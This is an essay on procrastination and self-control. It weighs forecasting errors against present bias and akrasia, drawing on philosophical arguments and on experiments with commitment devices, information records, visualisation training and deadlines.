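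Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, discusses cases where people predict that they will do what they think best. You might be certain that you will adopt a child, because a friend who knows you well is certain of it and you trust her, and still have to decide whether to. Evidence that you will adopt answers the question whether you will, but only reasons in favour of adopting answer the question whether to. Similarly, someone might agree to testify against an employer partly because she is confident that her nerve will hold. Hieronymi argues that if people may rely on evidence of their own steadiness, Procrastinate's mistake can't simply be relying on evidence of his weakness. His trouble is that his answers to the two questions conflict, and he can't count on himself to carry out his own plan.

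Both philosophers think that some ways of using such a forecast are wrong. In White's example, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's sooner or later, so he tells it now, when it will amuse a popular crowd. White objects that the crowd's amusement was never a good enough reason to tell, and that Pierre's expected failure doesn't make it one, even though a simple calculation of expected value seems to favour telling now because the secret will come out anyway. He proposes that people may settle for a second-best option only for reasons they would not have to set aside if they could trust themselves. Sparing your mother's feelings passes this test, because it is also a reason to telephone and be kind. Pierre would pass too if he told the secret now because he was likely to reveal it later in a more damaging setting.

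The test gives plausible results for the woman with the report. If she predicts on Monday that she won't write it, she can justifiably ask a colleague to take it over, since she planned to write it in order to get it done. But the prediction doesn't justify spending Monday evening watching television.

Following the test can mean giving something up for little benefit. White applies it to someone who expects to abandon a diet and therefore sees no point in refusing a pizza today. If the prediction is right, refusing gains him almost nothing, but White still thinks he should not treat his weakness as permission to eat it. People also usually underestimate their lapses when they plan ahead, so someone who becomes realistic about himself only when the pizza arrives may be making an excuse. On Ainslie's theory, such a forecast is also harmful, because expecting to fail later removes a reason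 to hold out now.

Expecting a lapse can also seem to justify a choice that makes the lapse more likely. White imagines Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps her last packet because she will probably relapse and cigarettes are expensive. His test allows her to keep it, since saving money is an innocent reason, but having the packet makes a relapse more likely. He suggests that when people choose among steps that would help them succeed, they should perhaps give less weight to what they would lose by failing, though he is unsure whether this needs a separate rule.

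Hieronymi ends by considering a person who foresaw her lapse, found no way to prevent it, and now faces the temptation. She may change her mind for a while about what is best, or she may still believe she has most reason to refuse and give in for reasons she does not think good enough. Hieronymi counts such cases as ordinary weakness of will, "no more puzzling for having been entirely predictable". The experienced payday borrowers may include such people, since they expected to borrow again and valued help in not doing so. But their predictions don't show what they thought best on the day they took out the next loan.

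## Which helps more, better information or binding oneself?

The payday borrowers who expected to borrow again already understood themselves fairly well, but they still valued a reward for staying out of debt. Someone who has only misjudged an outcome needs accurate information and would gain nothing from binding themselves. Which remedies work, and which ones people will pay for, is therefore evidence about what went wrong.

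For the woman with the unwritten report, the rival accounts predict the following.

| Her trouble | If she learns the true effort and benefit | If she sees a record of her past lapses | Does she want to be bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She misjudges the report, or the time she will have for it | She chooses better | She chooses better, if the record reveals what she misjudged | No |
| She is present-biased and unaware of it | No change | She still lapses, but begins to want binding | No |
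| She is present-biased and aware of it | No change | No change | Yes, if the price is low |
| She is akratic in the strict sense and aware of it | No change | No change | Yes, if the price is low |

Someone who expects to act against her judgement (akrasia) has as much reason to bind herself as someone who expects her judgement to change (present bias). Seeing which remedy works can help to distinguish bad forecasting from poor self-control, but it can't distinguish akrasia from present bias.

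### Two weeks of sliders

Breig and colleagues showed that unexpected demands on a person's time can make her look present-biased. They also ran an experiment to tell the two explanations apart, offering undergraduates $40 to finish two weeks of dull work. The main analysis covers the 209 who met every deadline.

Each Monday morning, a student divided ten tasks between that evening and Wednesday evening. Each task was to set 19 on-screen sliders to given numbers, which took the typical student 80 seconds. On Monday evening, just before starting, she divided the ten tasks again. The morning's division normally had a one-in-five chance of taking effect. She could raise that chance to four in five by accepting extra tasks on each evening, and the researchers recorded how many she would accept. If she preferred to stay flexible, they recorded how many tasks they would have to remove for her to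 commit. Neither division was ever certain to take effect, so students had a reason to take both seriously.

In the first week, 28 per cent of students would do at least one extra task to commit themselves, and 22 per cent would do at least one to avoid being committed. Breig and colleagues estimate from the students' wages that each task was worth 22 to 29 cents to the students. In the Berkeley experiment with Greek letters and Tetris, only 9 per cent would pay 25 cents for commitment. People may be more willing to give up a minute of effort than 25 cents.

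At the start of the second week, 109 of the students saw a message showing how they had divided the tasks on Monday morning, whether they had changed this in the evening, and how far their bedtimes had differed from their predictions. The message contained no criticism and did not mention commitment. These students then had to type an explanation of why someone's choices and predictions might change during the day. The other 100 students went straight to their decisions.

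The two theories predict different effects from the record. With no unexpected demands on her time, a student who gives Wednesday's effort a weight of β will do 10β / (1 + β) tasks on Monday evening. If β is 0.7, that is about four, although she planned five. Her belief about β is not in the formula, so if the record teaches her that she is present-biased, she will do four tasks again next Monday, but she will pay more to be held to five. An optimist who learns from the record that her Mondays are busier than she thought will plan fewer tasks for Monday, so she will have less to put off.

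Breig and colleagues found both effects. Among students who saw no record, each task put off in the first week was associated with 0.33 more tasks put off in the second. Seeing the record lowered that figure by 0.41, which removed the link between past and present deferral. For each task a student had put off, the record also raised the number of extra tasks she would accept in exchange for commitment by 0.44. Both results are statistically significant after correcting for multiple predictions, though the deferral result only barely is (p = 0.044).

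In the first week, students went to bed an average of 38 minutes later than they had planned. In the second, the record also reduced the chance that they would go to bed later than predicted. The chance fell by 13 percentage points, from about 62 per cent, and by 31 points among students whose first-week predictions had been one standard deviation worse than average. Students had no money at stake in these predictions, so the effect reached beyond the paid task. They may have gone to bed earlier or predicted later bedtimes.

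Breig and colleagues conclude that present bias can't be the only source of procrastination, and that optimism about one's time is another. They also classified individual students, pairing each one who had seen the record and had changed her division of tasks in the first week with the most similar student who had not seen it. If her deferral fell by more than her partner's, they classed her behaviour as belief-based, meaning that it came from optimism. If her demand for commitment rose by more, they classed it as discounting-based. They classed 39 per cent as belief-based, 25 per cent as discounting-based, 21 per cent as both and 15 per cent as neither.

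These percentages are weak evidence. Only about 15 per cent of all students put work off in the first week, and another 15 per cent brought work forward, so the percentages describe roughly 33 people. Even if the record had no effect, each student would have a roughly even chance of beating her partner on either measure, which would put about a quarter of the students in each class. With so few students, the figures Breig and colleagues report are not clearly different from that. When they instead used a statistical model to form four groups from the whole sample, the results were quite different. Only a tenth of students fell into the group in which the record clearly raised demand for commitment. In another group, with 42 per cent of the students, those who had postponed work postponed more after seeing the record. The average effects are stronger evidence, because they compare students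 whom the researchers assigned at random.

### What did the record teach them?

The fall in deferral supports the forecasting view only if the students learned about their time. They might instead have learned about themselves, or the message might only have reminded them to stick to their plans.

Students who saw the record seem to have changed their plans more than their work. For each task they had put off in the first week, they planned 0.29 fewer tasks for the second Monday and did 0.13 more that evening. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero alone, but together they make up the whole effect, so most of the improvement came from more realistic plans. Breig and colleagues' model predicts this for an optimist, who stops expecting free evenings. But a present-biased student who has learned that she does four tasks when she plans five might also write down four. In theory she should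 still ask for five, because she wants to do five and her morning choice could take effect. She will write four if she treats the question as a request for a prediction, as many people do with plans. The record would then have corrected her forecast of her own behaviour and left her forecast of outside demands unchanged.

To gauge what students had learned, Breig and colleagues asked them how busy they expected to be. Expected busyness rose among the students they had classed as belief-based, as it should have, but not by enough to rule out chance. They did not pay students for accurate forecasts, because students may feel bound to live up to a forecast they have given.

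The researchers also considered whether the message worked merely as a reminder. If it had made students want to look consistent, more of them should have chosen the same division in the evening as in the morning, but they did not. The effect was, if anything, larger among students who still changed their minds. If students had been trying to please the researchers, a message reporting both bad bedtimes and deferred tasks should have had more effect than one reporting deferred tasks alone, but it didn't. Neither check would detect a student who read the message and resolved to stay a little closer to her plan. Everyone who saw the record also had to explain why choices change during the day, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of being made to think about them. On Ainslie's theory, tonight's choice is a precedent for later ones, so a written record could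 strengthen a student's will without correcting any mistake about her time.

The rise in demand for commitment is ambiguous too. In the model, demand rises when a naive student discovers her bias, but an optimist's demand can rise or fall when she learns how often her evenings fill up. The design may also have understated present bias, because an evening choice might not take effect, and Reddinger found far greater present bias when workers knew that their choice would count.

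The paper has circulated since 2019 and appears only as a working paper in IDEAS's *Zachary Gideon Breig*, a list of the economist's publications that runs into 2026. The same three economists, Breig, Gibson and Shrader, planned a larger experiment that would answer some of these doubts. *Why Do People Change Their Work Plans?* (2023) describes their design, in which at least 1,000 people compete in pairs in an intelligence quiz. Winners get easy slider tasks in a later session and losers get hard ones, so the researchers create the unexpected demand. Before the next week's decisions, a third of the participants learn how they would have fared against two other people, which tells them about the demand to expect. Another third learn how their own work plans changed the week before, and the rest get no information.

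If optimism about outside demands causes the gap between people's plans and their choices, news about the contest should narrow it. If only the record of their own changes narrows it, they were probably learning about themselves or responding to a reminder. The contest does not perfectly separate mistakes about outside demands from mistakes about oneself, since someone who overrates her chances in an intelligence quiz is also misjudging herself.

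*Motivated Procrastination* (2024) tests more directly whether optimism causes delay. For four weeks, participants had to complete a cumbersome task without knowing how long it was. When the researchers gave them more room for wishful thinking about its length, they became more optimistic, which caused them to defer more work. Their memories were biased in the same direction, which is a reason to show people a written record rather than rely on their experience.

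### Training people to picture the future

If poor foresight makes people act impatiently, better information should make them more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite a campaign that explained to older American workers the benefits of claiming their state pension later. A year afterwards, early retirement was 4 percentage points lower. The campaign gave information about one decision, while other researchers have tried to improve people's ability to imagine outcomes, which should help with many decisions.

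*Can simple psychological interventions increase preventive health investment?* (John and Orkin, 2022) reports the largest such trial, which involved 3,750 young women in rural Kenya. Chlorine makes drinking water safe there, and a month's supply costs about 25 American cents, but only 3 per cent of households in the area had used it before researchers began promoting it. One group of women attended two sessions in which they pictured how their lives would turn out depending on what they did now. Another attended two sessions on making concrete plans and routines, and a comparison group attended two sessions about the birds of Kenya. All three groups also heard a short talk about chlorine, so differences in knowledge about it would not explain any difference between them. A fourth group only answered surveys.

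Twelve weeks later, the researchers visited homes unannounced and tested the water. The women who had practised visualisation were 5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to have chlorine in their water, an increase of 22 per cent. They reported 46 per cent fewer episodes of diarrhoea among their children. That is a larger drop than the extra chlorine would suggest, since in earlier trials a 1 per cent rise in chlorination was associated with about a 1 per cent fall in diarrhoea. The women may also have boiled more water or washed their hands more. They were saving 26 per cent more each week, although the sessions had covered savings only when the women raised the subject themselves. After nearly three years, their savings balances were 41 per cent higher than the comparison group's, and they were still 5 percentage points more likely to say they chlorinated their water,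 but the difference in diarrhoea had disappeared. The planning sessions had weaker effects, and chance could explain most of them.

John and Orkin tried to find out why visualisation worked. Standard measures of time preference, based on choices about work and money, did not change. But nearly three years later, women in the visualisation group reported clearer and more vivid pictures of the future, while women in the planning group did not. This fits the idea that visualisation improved women's forecasts without changing their preferences. Both kinds of training also increased self-efficacy, the belief that one can achieve what one sets out to do, by 0.15 standard deviations after visualisation and 0.11 after planning. Since planning raised self-efficacy nearly as much but changed behaviour much less, self-efficacy alone probably doesn't explain the results.

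The evidence for better forecasting is still indirect. As with the pretzels in Mischel's experiments, a more vivid picture of a sick child may change what a woman expects or only how strongly it moves her. The women who practised visualisation also joined more rotating savings clubs, whose members pay in on a fixed schedule. This is a little surprising if better foresight removes the need for binding, though women who want to save more have other reasons to join a club.

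In *Learning to see the world's opportunities*, Ashraf, Bryan and colleagues (2022) tried similar training with about 2,000 would-be entrepreneurs in Colombia, many of whom had lived through violence. One group took a ten-session business course in which they imagined scenes such as asking a bank for a loan. A second group took the same course with written exercises, such as listing the steps they would take at the bank. A third group took no course. Compared with the written course, the imagery course raised earnings by 0.19 standard deviations before the first pandemic lockdown and 0.14 after it.

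Those gains are smaller than they look, because people who took the written course did worse than people who took none. A later version, Ashraf, Bryan and colleagues (2025), describes the imagery as removing the harm of ordinary training, a more modest claim than making people richer. It adds a trial in which Eritrean refugees in Ethiopia were guided in imagining how their actions could lead to a good future. Afterwards they became more likely to work and better able to see such a future for themselves. In both countries, the people with the most severe trauma gained the most.

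The Colombian researchers found more evidence that the training worked through emotion than through foresight. People who had practised imagery were 8 percentage points more likely to visit a competitor's shop, which can bring unwelcome news. They were no more likely to introduce something new, which they might have done if they had become better at simulating the future. So the training may have helped them to face things they had been avoiding. That would help someone who puts off a report because she dreads it, whether or not she has misjudged its benefit.

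These trials show that changing how people think about the future can change their behaviour for years. They would be more relevant to the dispute if the researchers had also offered people a way to bind themselves.

### What happens when people can bind themselves

*Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2014) reviews several studies in which people accepted restrictions and benefited. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin found that a savings account with commitment features led customers in the Philippines to save more. Thaler and Benartzi invited employees to commit part of their future pay rises to their pensions. Many joined, and after 40 months their savings had risen considerably. Giné, Karlan and Zinman let smokers deposit money that they would get back only if a test after six months found no nicotine. Smokers offered this option were more likely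 than others to pass another test at twelve months, when they no longer had money at stake.

Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan found that workers would choose "dominated" contracts, which can pay less than the ordinary contract but never more. Such a contract makes sense for a worker who expects to slack off, and the workers in the study used it to increase their output.

However, according to a review by Frank Schilbach that Breig and colleagues cite, people in most earlier experiments would pay little or nothing for commitment. Schilbach's own study of alcohol in India was an exception, with high demand for help in limiting drinking. Casaburi and Macchiavello found another in the Kenyan dairy trade, where less frequent payments served as the commitment. Part of the difference may be that drinkers have had many chances to learn how an evening goes, while students counting zeros or moving sliders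 have had none. The stakes may explain more of it.

Bisin and Hyndman (2020) shows that people can want a restriction that does not help them. Students at New York University had to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words in their own time. Some had one list and a week to do it, for $20. Others had three lists and two weeks, for $15 each. In each version, some students had only the final deadline, and others could set themselves earlier ones that the researchers would enforce. In the three-list version, the researchers set evenly spaced deadlines for a third group.

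A person with a consistent plan would gain nothing from setting a deadline and would lose the chance to wait for a less busy day, yet a sizeable group of students set themselves one. Those who described themselves as less conscientious were more likely to do so, and they also finished later, which suggests that they knew something about their weakness. But the deadlines did not make students finish more lists or finish them earlier.

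The failure came partly from bad forecasting. Before starting, students overestimated how many lists they would complete. They tended to start close to the deadline and then made mistakes. The software showed that a list contained an error but not where, and they often ran out of time to find it. A student who gave up on one list was likely to abandon the rest. A deadline guards against putting a job off, but it makes things worse for someone who has underestimated the job, because it leaves less time to recover from a failed attempt.

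The earlier version of the paper shows how easily researchers can confuse the two faults. When Bisin and Hyndman estimated present bias from the lists students completed in the single-list version, they found that biased students gave the future 77 per cent less weight (β = 0.23). When they used the times when students attempted a list, the reduction was 38 per cent (β = 0.62). If a researcher counts only finished lists, a student who tried on time and failed looks like one who never got round to it.

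Students who seemed present-biased put off a single list, but when they had three they behaved much like everyone else, even without intermediate deadlines. Those who set themselves deadlines for the three lists had apparently underestimated their self-control. Bisin and Hyndman suggest that a series of similar jobs prompts people to manage themselves, as Ainslie's theory also predicts. Other studies of student work have found mixed results on deadlines. Ariely and Wertenbroch found that evenly spaced deadlines improved performance, but Burger, Charness and Lynham found no benefit.

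### Why take-up settles so little

Present-biased people may turn down a commitment device, so low take-up doesn't show that few people have the bias. Naive people see no need for a device, and the wish to stay free in case a child falls ill can be enough to deter a sophisticated person. Suppose the woman with the report knows that her β is 0.7 and that she won't write on Tuesday unless something makes her. On four Tuesdays out of five, writing would take 6 units of effort and bring 8 units of benefit. On the fifth her child is ill, and writing would take 16 units of effort for the same benefit. If she binds herself, she gains 2 units four times in five and loses 8 units once in five, which comes to 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0. If she stays free she never writes, which is also worth 0. She therefore gains nothing by binding herself, even though her bias keeps her from writing on the Tuesdays when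 it would be worthwhile. If her child were ill any more often, binding herself would leave her worse off.

Breig and colleagues offer their results as a further explanation of low demand, since optimists turn commitment down too.

High take-up is no easier to interpret, because some people accept contracts they have misunderstood. Breig and colleagues report that Carrera and colleagues traced some excess demand for commitment to such misunderstandings. In that study, giving people information about their own and others' past choices reduced demand. In Breig and colleagues' experiment, information about people's own past choices raised it.

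Partial naivety can explain both results. Suppose the woman's β is 0.7 but she believes it will be 0.74. She expects to value the report at 0.74 × 8 = 5.92 on Tuesday, just short of the 6 units of effort it takes. A penalty of 0.1, payable at once, therefore seems enough to make her write, and she accepts it. When Tuesday comes, she values the report at only 5.6. The penalty is too small to close the gap of 0.4, so she watches television and pays. If someone had first shown her how she really behaves, she would have refused this contract, knowing it would fail, and looked for one with a penalty above 0.4. Better information therefore lowers demand for weak commitments and raises it for strong ones. The commitment Breig and colleagues offered was fairly strong, since it made the morning's plan very likely to take effect whatever the student wanted by the evening. Bisin and Hyndman cite field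 evidence by Anett John that partly naive people are more likely to choose weak commitments and then default on them.

Someone who breaks a commitment may not have been wrong to accept it. In a thesis at the California Institute of Technology, Detkova argues that people may accept a contract knowing that they could fail. In her laboratory experiment, about a third of the choices to commit reflected this kind of planning. The woman with the report might sensibly accept a penalty that makes her write on most Tuesdays, even if she has to pay it when her child is ill.

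People can also pay for protection against a temptation they would have resisted. This is reasonable in Gul and Pesendorfer's model but a waste for someone who simply misjudges herself. Ek and Samahita (2022), in *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, looked for such waste in an online experiment. People doing a tedious job alongside tempting YouTube videos could pay for a device that removed the videos. The device worked only some of the time, so the researchers could see whether people who had paid for it but still faced the videos gave in. Someone who paid and then ignored the videos showed that she could resist them, though resisting may still have been unpleasant.

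A person's wish to bind themselves is most informative when they have a record of lapses, understand the contract, and still want it after seeing that record. A forecasting error about the task does not easily explain this combination.
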